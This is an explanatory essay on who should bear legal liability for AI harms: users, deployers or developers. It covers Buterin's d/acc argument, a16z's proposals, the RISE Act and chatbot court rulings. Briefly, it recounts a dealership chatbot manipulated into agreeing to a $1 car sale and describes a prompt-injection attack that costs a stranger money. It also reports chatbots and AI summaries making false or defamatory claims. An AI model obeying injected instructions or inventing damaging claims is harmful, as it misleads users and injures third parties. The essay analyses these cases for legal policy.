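# User, deployer or developer liability for AI harms: the decentralist case and the objections to it

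## What liability is and who in the AI supply chain can bear it

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It can arise from a contract, in which one party has promised to bear certain losses, or from tort law, which makes people answer for damage to others whether or not they agreed to. When an AI system causes harm, the law can place this duty on the person or organisation using the system, the business that supplied the application, the company that trained the underlying model, or several of them at once. Legislatures and courts are still working out which. The choice determines who compensates the victim and gives whoever must pay a reason to prevent the harm, including by controlling what other people do.

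### From model to application to user

A farm manager asks a crop-planning application to schedule and run the week's spraying. The application adds its own instructions, field maps and a weather forecast to the request, then sends everything to a language model that another company trained. The model returns a plan, which the application passes to the farm's automatic sprayer. The sprayer runs in wind that is far too strong, and herbicide drifts onto a neighbour's orchard and kills it.

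The company that trained the model is the developer. The software company is the deployer, an intermediary that offers an AI system, or a product built on one, to users. The farm is the user, because it directed the system to a task. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same chain and add a recipient, who is affected by the system's action but had no part in producing it. The neighbour is the recipient in the spraying case. Real chains are often longer, with several deployers working in sequence or side by side, but they can also be shorter. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) on a home computer is both deployer and user, and the developer may never learn that this person exists.

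Legal texts use some of these words differently. Reed and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer". The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, had to put them in a separate category.

Knowledge is scattered along the chain. The developer chose the training data and methods, can test the model before release and knows many of the ways it fails, but does not know that this farm has an orchard next door. The deployer decided to send plans straight to the sprayer without anyone confirming them, and could have built in a wind limit. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, according to Reed and colleagues, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm happens. The manager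 knows the land and could have checked the wind, but may never have heard that the model misreads wind speeds. Commercial secrecy probably accounts for some of these gaps. Others are unintended, because a risk can come from the way two components interact and appear only in use. Control is just as scattered, and people have even less of it when the system is an agent, since the user then sets the goal and the software picks the means.

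### Fault, defects and shares of the loss

Most accident law is based on negligence. A party is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused foreseeable harm to someone it owed a duty of care. Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how the existing English rules apply to unintended AI harms in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, and Whittaker summarises their conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. A careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

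Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer to the question of what counts as reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and a harbormaster who worked for a shipping company, the Grace Line, badly readjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, and the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have noticed the leak had left twenty-one hours before the barges broke away.

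The court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was itself careless. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if

$$B < P \times L.$$

The owner should have had someone aboard, because the harbour was crowded and it was during working hours. Economists usually read the Hand formula as comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would remove.

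The same case illustrates vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongdoing at work. The Grace Line had to pay because its harbormaster had been careless at his job, whether or not the company itself had done anything wrong. Because an AI system is not a legal person, as Whittaker explains, nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. The farm can still be liable for a manager who uses the system wrongfully.

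The barge case also shows what happens when several parties are at fault. The Second Circuit meant the barge's owner, the Grace Line and the tug's owner to bear a third each of the loss from the sinking, and the Grace Line and the tug's owner to bear half each of the loss from the collision. But the barge's owner could collect all of the collision damages from the Grace Line, which then had to recover the tug's half from a fund limited under maritime law. If the fund ran short, the Grace Line had to bear the shortfall. Under this rule, called joint and several liability, any liable party can be made to pay the whole loss and must then recover the others' shares itself. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, and the victim bears the share of anyone who cannot pay. Legislators can also tell courts how to work out the shares. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions,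 which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes, bases developers' and deployers' shares on their relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Anglo-American law reserves it for a short list of activities, such as blasting, keeping wild animals and transporting nuclear materials.

Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm that a defective product causes. In Britain it is strict, but pure software probably does not count as "goods" under the current statute, so the rule covers a robot but most likely not a chatbot. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. The traditional doctrine also assumes that the defect was there when the product left the factory,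 which is hard to apply to a model that other people can alter afterwards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes that when someone downstream removes a model's safeguards, the developer's liability should shrink and the deployer's or user's should grow.

Contracts between the companies in a supply chain generally determine which of them ends up paying. For example, a developer might indemnify a deployer, which means promising to cover the deployer's liability to others. The neighbour with the dead orchard signed no contract, so their claim depends on tort law.

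### How liability changes behaviour

One purpose of liability is compensation. Economists stress another, which is to make people take precautions that are worth their cost. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the standard account, in which the aim is to minimise the sum of what people spend on care and the harm they should still expect, rather than to prevent every accident, which would usually cost too much.

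Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion harm, and that an extra safeguard costing $50,000 would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. Expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, falls from $1 million to $100,000. The safeguard saves $900,000 for an outlay of $50,000, so under Hand's formula anyone who could have added it and did not is negligent. (A safeguard with the same effect but a price of $950,000 would be a waste, even though it costs less than the $1 million of expected harm that was there to begin with.)

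A self-interested company would add the safeguard under some liability rules but not others. The table shows the case where the company could pay the full $1 billion.

| Rule | Company's expected cost without the safeguard | Company's expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50,000 |
| Negligence | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Strict liability | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |

With no liability, the company does not buy the safeguard. Under strict liability, it buys the safeguard because its expected costs are $1 million without it and $150,000 with it, the same as the total costs to society. Under negligence, it also buys the safeguard, because spending $50,000 frees it from liability entirely, but victims then bear the remaining $100,000 of expected harm.

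Who pays for that leftover harm can determine whether the company runs the system at all. Suppose running it earns the company $120,000 before any of these costs. Under negligence, the company spends $50,000 on care, keeps $70,000 and goes ahead, even though care and expected harm total $150,000 and the project is a net loss to society. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the harm, so it doesn't run the system. Shavell concludes that both rules can produce the right amount of care, but negligence lets people engage in a dangerous activity too much as long as they are careful. Strict liability therefore suits activities that remain risky even when done carefully.

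Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply. The judge needs to know how large the loss was and who caused it. Under negligence, the judge must also work out what precautions were available, what they cost and how well they would have worked. The negligence standard tends to omit precautions that a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver glances at the mirror (Shavell's example). A developer's choices during training are at least as hard for a court to observe.

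The theory assumes that the victim can find the responsible party and prove the cause, that the court sets the right standard, and that the defendant can pay, since a company with $1 million in assets has little reason to worry about the other $999 million of a $1 billion harm. AI makes these assumptions much harder to meet. The evidence is also thin. When Shavell surveyed research on whether liability reduces accidents, he found only a limited amount, much of it about cars.

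### When more than one party can take care

If the loss should fall on one party, the usual choice is the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The idea owes most to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose writings between 1961 and 1970 were the first analytical studies of how liability rules affect behaviour. In Shavell's illustration, one party can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the other can prevent the same loss by spending 20. Only the first party should act, and making it liable gets it to do so. In the spraying case, the least-cost avoider may well be the deployer, who could add a wind limit with a few lines of code.

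Shavell warns against relying too heavily on the principle, which applies when either party's precaution alone would eliminate the risk. In most accidents both parties should take precautions, and searching for the single cheapest avoider then leads to the wrong rule.

In a variation on the $1 billion example, the developer can still spend $50,000 to cut the risk tenfold, and the deployer can also spend $20,000 on monitoring that halves whatever risk remains.

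| Who takes care | Chance of the harm | Expected harm | Spending on care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Deployer only | 1 in 2,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $520,000 |
| Developer only | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Both | 1 in 20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $120,000 |

The best outcome is for both to take care. If the law makes only the deployer liable, the deployer pays for monitoring, the developer has no legal reason to spend anything, and the total cost is $520,000. If the law makes only the developer liable, the deployer stops monitoring and the total is $150,000. Sparing either party raises the total cost, but in this example sparing the developer raises it far more, because the developer's precaution prevents more of the harm. Different numbers could reverse that result. Much of the disagreement over AI liability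 is about which row of such a table describes the real world.

A party that isn't liable may still take care if somebody pays it to. A deployer that bears the whole loss and already does its own monitoring would cut its expected costs by $450,000 if the developer added the $50,000 safeguard, so both could gain if the deployer paid the developer to add it. For this to work, the deployer must be able to check that the developer did the work, and the two must be able to bargain, though someone who has downloaded an open-weight model may have nobody to bargain with.

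Courts can also get both precautions by holding the developer liable only if it skipped the reasonable safeguard, and making the deployer bear the loss in every other case. The developer then spends $50,000 to avoid liability, and the deployer, left with $100,000 of expected harm, spends $20,000 to halve it. Shavell proves a result of this kind for injurers and victims, with drivers and cyclists as the example. However, a court has to know what care to expect of the developer, and that generally also depends on what the deployer could have done.

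### Why a decentralist cares where liability falls

Liability for other people's actions also gives the liable party a reason to supervise them. An employer that must pay for accidents its employees cause has reason to choose employees carefully, instruct and watch them, and cut back on risky work. Shavell counts this among the advantages of vicarious liability. A model developer that must pay for harm its customers cause has the same reasons, though it may have millions of customers it doesn't know.

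Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is wary of giving a few companies that kind of supervision. His programme, d/acc, is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. *d/acc* (2025) describes it as speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filtering, early detection of pandemics and more secure software, without handing more power to central authorities. He argues that free and decentralized societies do best when defence is easy, and that where defence is hard, someone eventually takes over as protector and stays in charge. He wants to avoid what can be called central gatekeeping, in which a few firms or authorities decide who may use a technology and for what. Liability can lead to central gatekeeping even if no law requires it. A developer afraid of paying for strangers' acts can keep its model closed,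 run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to verify customers' identities, monitor their use, or refuse to serve whole regions of the world. Buterin leans towards liability close to the point of use partly to keep those pressures small.

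## The case for making users liable

Buterin set out his view of AI liability in one part of his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. He was answering critics from the AI safety community, who argued that speeding up defensive technology would not be enough. If superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, they said, governments also have to slow the dangerous technology down through regulation. Buterin had largely not addressed the question a year earlier. This time he considered which rules he would support if the critics were right, and liability was his first answer.

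### Buterin's argument

Buterin's argument for user liability rests on control. The people who train a general-purpose model often cannot tell how their choices will affect what somebody later does with it, whereas the user "decides exactly how the AI is used". He therefore calls user liability the most incentive-compatible option, since the person who has to pay is the one whose choices the law is meant to influence.

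The argument that users should be liable because they chose how to use the system is convincing for someone who asks a chatbot to write a phishing email. It is less convincing for a farm manager whose AI-controlled sprayer kills a neighbour's orchard, because the manager chose the task but may have had no way of knowing that the model misreads wind speeds. Economists would instead ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That tends to be the user when the user means harm, but someone else when the system malfunctions.

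Buterin also expects user liability to affect what kind of AI companies build. He wants "mecha suits for the human mind", tools that extend a person's abilities as a piloted robot suit extends the body, rather than new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life. A tool that keeps responding to its user's intentions would do something catastrophic only if the user wanted it to, while a self-sustaining agent might do so even if no user wanted it. Liability favours the tool because a business that must pay for the harm its AI causes will pay more for a system it can steer, and developers who want to sell to that business will build one.

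Whether liability leads a company to supervise an AI agent depends on the odds of an accident. Suppose that letting the agent work unsupervised saves the company $100,000 a year in wages and adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $50 million accident. The expected cost of the accident is $50,000 a year, so a liable company still picks the unsupervised agent. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $500,000 and the company keeps a person in charge. Liability thus gives companies a reason to weigh the risks of autonomy against the savings without forbidding it, but this only works if they have a fair idea of the risk, which early adopters of a new kind of agent may not.

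Buterin still prefers human-directed tools. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, in February 2026 he told a developer who had posted about a new AI agent that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world. A month later, his *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) argued for AI as a bicycle for the mind and against the ambition to automate everything as fast as possible.

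His next reason, the one most specific to d/acc, is that liability close to the point of use creates the least pressure towards central gatekeeping. Buterin fears closed models, identity checks, and quiet collusion between governments and companies to restrict people. He compares this collusion to "debanking", in which banks close or refuse the accounts of disfavoured customers. A user who fears a lawsuit can take more care or stop using the tool, but cannot cut anybody else off.

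Buterin considers identity checks a serious drawback, even if they improve safety, and a 2024 interview he gave to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, helps to explain why. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 percent. But he also took seriously the fear that AI would lead to a totalitarian world government, and said that putting all the power into one organisation would create a Big Brother from which nobody could escape. On that view, a rule that makes a few companies supervise everyone makes such a government more likely.

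Finally, Buterin thinks liability holds up better than technical regulation, which can stop making sense when the technology it was written for changes. His example is using training cost to decide which models a law covers, as in SB 1047, a California bill he otherwise defended against the claim that it threatened open source. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold, and costs were shifting from training models to running them. A liability rule needs no such threshold because it is based on the damage done.

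The drawback of this flexibility is that a judge must decide, only after the harm, what reasonable care meant for a technology that did not exist when the last case came to court. Buterin himself identifies a bigger problem with the liability rule he prefers. It does not deal with actors who are above the law, and he thinks militaries are the most likely culprits in a superintelligence disaster.

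### His concessions and the "tax" on control

Buterin does not propose that only users should be liable. He acknowledges the standard objection that users may be anonymous or have little money, which would leave nobody to pay for a catastrophe. He thinks people overstate this objection, because the average customer of an AI developer is large enough to be worth suing. But he calls it "still a valid argument", because the law has to give somebody with the resources to take the right amount of care a reason to do so. Deployers and developers are easy to find, and both have a lot of influence over how safe a model is.

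Buterin therefore finds deployer liability reasonable. He thinks the problem critics often raise, that it cannot work for open-weight models, is manageable, because the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway. If they turn out to be open, he writes, deployer liability will not be very useful but will not do much harm. He gives the same answer for developer liability, and adds that an open model at least has a "speed-bump", because people have to fine-tune it (train it a little further) before it will do what its developer trained it to refuse.

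That answer works better for deployers than for developers. If people run an open-weight model at home, there may be no separate deployer to sue, and then a rule aimed at deployers has no effect. But the company that published the weights can still be identified and has assets, so a court could order it to pay for harm that other people caused with the model. A company that expects this may decide not to publish, which is what Buterin wants to avoid.

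A more general principle in the essay partly solves the problem. Buterin suggests a "tax" on control. People may build things whether or not they control them, but if they do, they must use 20% of that control for society's purposes. The figure is not a share of damages, and he offers no way to measure it. The idea is that duties should come with power. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off customers, so it would owe a good deal. A company that has published the weights can do neither, so it would owe less. Nobody would have to become a gatekeeper to comply, since the tax falls only on existing gatekeepers.

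But the tax also rewards developers for giving up control. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon could reduce its obligations by publishing the weights, which it could never recall. Buterin wants this openness for harmless models, but the law would also reduce a developer's liability for releasing a dangerous one, when it should increase it. A defender of the tax could reply that publishing a dangerous model is itself a careless act for which a court can make the developer pay. That seems right, but it makes the open-weight developer liable again, for reasons unrelated to how much control it kept.

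Buterin also suggests liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, but warns against too much enthusiasm for "putting liability everywhere", because people without much money or power need to be able to innovate without fear of lawsuits. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would turn to a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. He describes both liability and the computing cut as stopgaps that buy time for better defences.

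His later writing is more about concentrated power than about who should pay. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) attacks the idea that the more responsible AI companies should race to build dangerous systems first and then use their lead to make them safe. He would rather combine public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, and he argues that publicly available weights can reduce the advantage of closed laboratories. This fits a little awkwardly with his 2025 essay, in which he could accept developer liability partly because the most powerful models would probably be closed. If open models catch up, as he now hopes they will, he loses that reason for accepting it, and his case depends far more on the tax.

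### Software's liability wall

Something close to user liability already exists for ordinary software in the United States, although no legislature chose it. Dean Ball calls it a "liability wall" in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Most tort law deals with physical harm, and it is hard to prove that something intangible caused such harm. Lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in programming, and developers disclaim all liability in terms of service that customers must accept and cannot negotiate.

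In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball describes how manufacturers of physical goods lost the protection of similar disclaimers. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of American judges and scholars, including Calabresi, argued that companies should pay for the harm their products cause. The companies would then buy insurance and compete to make the safest goods, in what Ball calls a "race to the top". In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that a seller could not escape strict liability by limiting its obligations in a contract.

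Ball thinks this revolution failed. In his view, the evidence that it saved lives is mixed and the costs were large. Medical malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, some towns could not get insurance, and many vaccine makers went out of business or left the American market. This is a critic's history, and it does not separate the effects of liability from those of other changes in the same years, such as new environmental rules. Ball also points out that victims sue the richest party they can plausibly blame, even if someone else is more culpable. If the driver who hits you has no insurance or savings, a lawyer will look for a flaw in the car, because the carmaker has plenty of money. This matters a great deal for AI, because a law that calls the user primarily liable may do little for a developer if it leaves the developer open to suit.

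Software's protection from liability is already weakening. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over the software that managed iPhone batteries, and Snap, the social media company, faced claims that a filter showing how fast users were moving had led to car crashes. Ball expects AI to weaken that protection further. Courts created most of America's strict liability system without legislation, so developers who defeat every liability bill could still lose in court.

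Ball worries about what lawsuits could do to AI, but he doubts that users should bear all of its risks. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in material that a company's AI system reads (prompt injection), and the system then causes a stranger to lose money. The company could not have foreseen it. An AI sales agent might also defame a competitor while trying to close a deal. If the user is not to blame in such cases and nobody can sue the developer, nobody is responsible, and Ball does not believe the public will accept that for long.

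He considers two compromises, in which developers would get protection from lawsuits either by submitting to a central regulator or by meeting an industry standard of good practice. But he is more interested in bringing back contracts. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate terms for each commercial use of an agent, so a florist might get a generous indemnity and a hospital a much smaller one. The contract could also set aside compensation for third parties. In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims.

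A reader objected that contracts are voluntary and that the hard question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who never signed one. Ball replied in the discussion on Hyperdimensional that people merely assume negligence suits will work, and that random judges and juries should not decide such technical matters. His reply explains why he dislikes the courts but leaves open who would compensate the stranger. His best answer is in the essay itself, where he suggests that lawmakers could set minimum terms for the contracts. Those terms could presumably include cover for bystanders. He does not claim that the scheme would deal with catastrophes. He writes that managers tend to put losses of that size out of their minds, so liability alone gives them only a weak reason to prevent such losses.

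### Andreessen Horowitz's presumption against the user

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) would write much of the developers' protection into law. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* sets out ten principles, including a rebuttable presumption that users are liable for the outputs they prompt. The firm invests in AI companies, so it stands to gain from rules under which they pay less. It replies that its funds run for ten to twenty years and would suffer if unsafe products turned the public against AI.

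A presumption is what a court assumes until someone shows otherwise. Under this one, a person harmed by a prompted output would normally recover from the user, and could recover from the developer only by showing that the developer was clearly responsible. The firm's example is a developer that deliberately designs a product to do wrong, whatever its users intend. Developers could often use the presumption to have a case dismissed before the two sides must hand over documents. Early dismissal would save a lot of money for a start-up with no lawyer on staff, but it would be hard on some victims, because the evidence that a developer was careless is usually in the developer's own files.

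a16z does not make clear how much a victim would have to prove. Its principle allows for exceptions "when providers are at fault", which should include ordinary carelessness, but the example involves intent. Elsewhere a16z accepts that a plaintiff can win a design-defect claim by showing that a safer design existed and that its benefits outweighed its costs, which is close to Hand's formula. If that is enough to rebut the presumption, careless developers remain liable and victims only have a harder time getting to trial, but if victims must show something like intent, the presumption makes developers nearly immune.

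The firm also disputes the argument that developers are the least-cost avoiders. It admits that developers and deployers are better placed than users to make a system safer, since users cannot change a model's weights, but it thinks the changes would often be too broad. For example, an application might refuse to produce illegal content by default, but produce it if a user keeps trying manipulative prompts. To bring that risk close to zero, the provider might make everyone use structured prompts, refuse whole categories of questions or give blander answers. This would make the tool worse for honest users in order to stop a few people from misusing it.

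A court applying Hand's formula should count that drawback as part of the burden of the precaution. But it is only a reason not to require zero risk, which negligence law doesn't require anyway. The argument does not help a developer that left out an inexpensive fix honest users would never have noticed.

The presumption reflects a wider preference for punishing harmful use over regulating development. a16z argues that prosecuting fraudsters is a more sensible way to stop fraud than making every toolmaker assess how someone might commit fraud with its tool. Audits, impact assessments and lawsuits burden start-ups most. The firm warns of a "liability cartel", a market left to the few companies rich enough to survive many court cases. It also shares Buterin's worry that developer liability would discourage companies from releasing open models.

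The firm accepts that this approach fails without enforcement, and asks for more money, staff and technical expertise for the enforcement agencies. It also acknowledges that stricter rules may be needed when children use AI or when the subject is medicine or mental health.

Two other proposals would limit how much developers pay when they lose a lawsuit. The first would have courts apply several liability, so that a developer pays only for its own share of the fault. The second would have lawmakers consider caps on damages and a deadline that bars claims a fixed time after a product's release. These limits would follow American laws that protect the makers of vaccines and small aircraft.

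A cap on damages can remove the incentive that liability is supposed to create. In the earlier example, a company can spend $50,000 to cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If damages are capped at $40 million, its expected liability without the safeguard falls from $1 million to $40,000, which is less than the safeguard costs. The company would then skip the safeguard under either negligence or strict liability, even though it would reduce expected harm by $900,000. The firm suggests no figure for the cap, and any cap above about $56 million would keep the safeguard in this example worth buying. Still, a cap weakens the incentive most for rare and very large harms, which are the ones people fear most from AI.

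### The RISE Act

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower version in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its AI makes while a "learned professional" is using it to serve a client. A learned professional is someone who holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer.

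To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish a model card before deployment, describing the training data, test results, intended uses and known limitations. It must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that set the system's basic behaviour, including the hidden prompt that the system receives before a user types anything, any guiding document used in training and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of how the product tends to fail and what it is suitable for.

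Senator Cynthia Lummis defends her bill by arguing that professionals already have a duty to check their tools and stand behind their advice. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) adds that current rules expose developers to lawsuits even when a trained professional has used their product responsibly, and that standards differ from state to state. She denies that the bill gives AI blanket immunity.

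One of the main objections to Buterin's starting point is that users decide how to use an AI without knowing how it fails. The bargain answers this objection because the developer has to tell users how the AI fails, and they have the training to understand the explanation. The bargain does less to avoid overfitting to current technology. Terms such as "model card" and "system prompt" describe how companies built and documented AI in 2025, and a future system may not have much that corresponds to them.

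A developer loses the protection if it was reckless or engaged in willful misconduct, and the bill does not affect claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer also loses the protection if it fails to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault, and that failure causes a later harm. Ordinary carelessness alone does not remove the protection. The bill defines an "error" to include false or misleading output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A developer could therefore foresee a harm, describe the problem in its documentation, decline to make a cheap repair and owe nothing unless a court found this reckless.

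The bill counts anyone who markets an AI product under their own brand as a "developer", so its protection would extend to many deployers. The immunity applies to civil liability in general, so it would seem to stop claims by bystanders as well as by the professional's clients.

The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* places it with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill's proposed effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

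Other members of Congress favor the opposite approach. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties want AI makers and users to face civil and criminal liability, so that companies have more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents.

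### One accident under each rule

A licensed engineer at a small firm wants to use cheaper beams for a hotel balcony. She asks a model for calculations that will get the design approved under the building code. The model's calculations use an invented figure for the steel's strength, she signs the drawings without checking it, and the balcony collapses under a guest. The guest's losses are $3 million, of which the firm and its insurer can pay $1 million. The developer had disclosed that its model sometimes invents figures when users press for a particular answer. The developer could have fixed this at little expense but did not. Suppose a court weighing everyone's conduct would put 70% of the fault on the firm and 30% on the developer.

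The firm is liable under all four approaches and cannot excuse itself by blaming the AI. The approaches differ on the developer's liability, and therefore on who bears the $2 million that the firm cannot pay.

| Approach | When the developer pays | What the guest collects |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin | When it has the resources and control to prevent such harm; he gives no formula | Between $1 million and $3 million |
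| a16z | If the guest rebuts the presumption, and then only its 30% | $1 million, or $1.9 million if the guest succeeds |
| RISE Act | If it was reckless or broke the disclosure conditions | $1 million if the immunity holds |
| Ball's contracts | If its contract with the firm covers third parties | $1 million plus whatever the contract provides |

These positions differ most when the developer knows of a fault and could fix it at little cost. Under the RISE Act, disclosing the fault is enough, so liability to professionals' clients gives the developer no further reason to repair it. Under a16z's presumption, the developer's liability depends on whether carelessness is enough to rebut the presumption. Buterin generally leans towards user liability, but he wants the law to give somebody with resources a reason to take care, and in this case the obvious candidate is the developer. He would probably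 be closer here to people who want developers to pay than to the venture capitalists who share his liking for open models.

If a homeowner with no training asks the same question about a balcony at home, the RISE Act no longer protects the developer, because no professional is involved. The presumption still applies, since the homeowner typed the prompt. Lummis would shift the loss onto users because they are experts, while a16z would shift it onto whoever gave the instruction, including the users least able to spot a bad answer.

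They also disagree about disclosure. a16z counts compelled disclosures among the burdens that put start-ups at a disadvantage. Lummis makes immunity conditional on disclosure, and Hyperdimensional's contract scheme needs it too, because customers cannot negotiate over risks they don't know about.

If the engineer had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on the firm's own computer, Buterin's tax on control would fall much more lightly on the developer, which could no longer correct that copy. The presumption would work as before. Under the RISE Act, the developer would still be expected to keep its documentation up to date, even for a model it had stopped working on. Ball's scheme would be hard to apply, since the engineer could have installed the model without negotiating with anyone.

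## The case for making deployers liable, and for sharing liability along the chain

A deployer decides where a model works, which tools it can operate and who checks its output. In December 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealership's website persuaded its chatbot to agree to sell a Chevy Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that the chatbot was more or less plain ChatGPT, barely adapted to selling cars. The remedy was to switch it off and add safeguards, neither of which required changing the model.

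The deployer is the least-cost avoider of mistakes that are specific to its business. A car dealer knows that its chatbot should never agree a price, but OpenAI cannot foresee the needs of every business that will use its model. The deployer is also easy to find, since a customer who gets a wrong answer on an airline's website knows which airline to sue, but probably not whose model the airline rents. Most deployers have revenue and some assets, unlike many individual users.

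There are also far more deployers than companies training frontier models. That should appeal to a decentralist, because if one cautious deployer turns a customer away, the customer can try another. Deployers might still end up as gatekeepers, however.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their inaccuracies, and a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. If they could avoid this by blaming an AI, he writes, employers would have a reason to replace people with software that is cheaper and also frees them from liability for its mistakes. The comparison with employees is not exact, since nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. But courts have reached much the same result by treating an AI's output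 as the company's own statement.

### Chatbots in court

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare after travelling, but the airline gave it only to people who asked beforehand, and it refused his claim. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

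A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, took the same view on May 12, 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment business owned by two doctors, had a chatbot that falsely told visitors the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. A consumer association sued under unfair competition law. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the judges refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, regardless of what data had gone into it. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling is not final.

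DLA Piper suspects that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their websites say. That is plausible for false statements to customers, since companies are already responsible for their advertising. But both disputes were small, and neither involved physical injury to a stranger.

The best-known German ruling concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on May 28. People who searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam" had received a summary that began "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The summaries also linked the publisher to companies it had nothing to do with. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source the summaries cited, a law firm's article, did not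 mention the publisher.

German courts had long held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone told them of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to Google's AI summaries, because the AI had organised the material in its own words and made claims found in none of the sources. The publisher could not sue the websites for claims they had never published. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers. The court answered that a false statement that makes sense on its own does not become acceptable just because a reader could check it.

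In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees an emerging line of German rulings and concludes that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. That goes further than the Munich judgment. The court attributed the summaries to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google is both the developer and the deployer. A florist who rents a chatbot can't influence its algorithms, so the Hamm decision is the better guide to the florist's position.

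The Munich case also gives little guidance on compensation, because the publisher and its subsidiary asked for an injunction, which in German law does not depend on fault. The court granted it, with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition. It left open whether Google has to check its summaries before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained and Google had still not checked. Google says it will appeal, according to Security Management.

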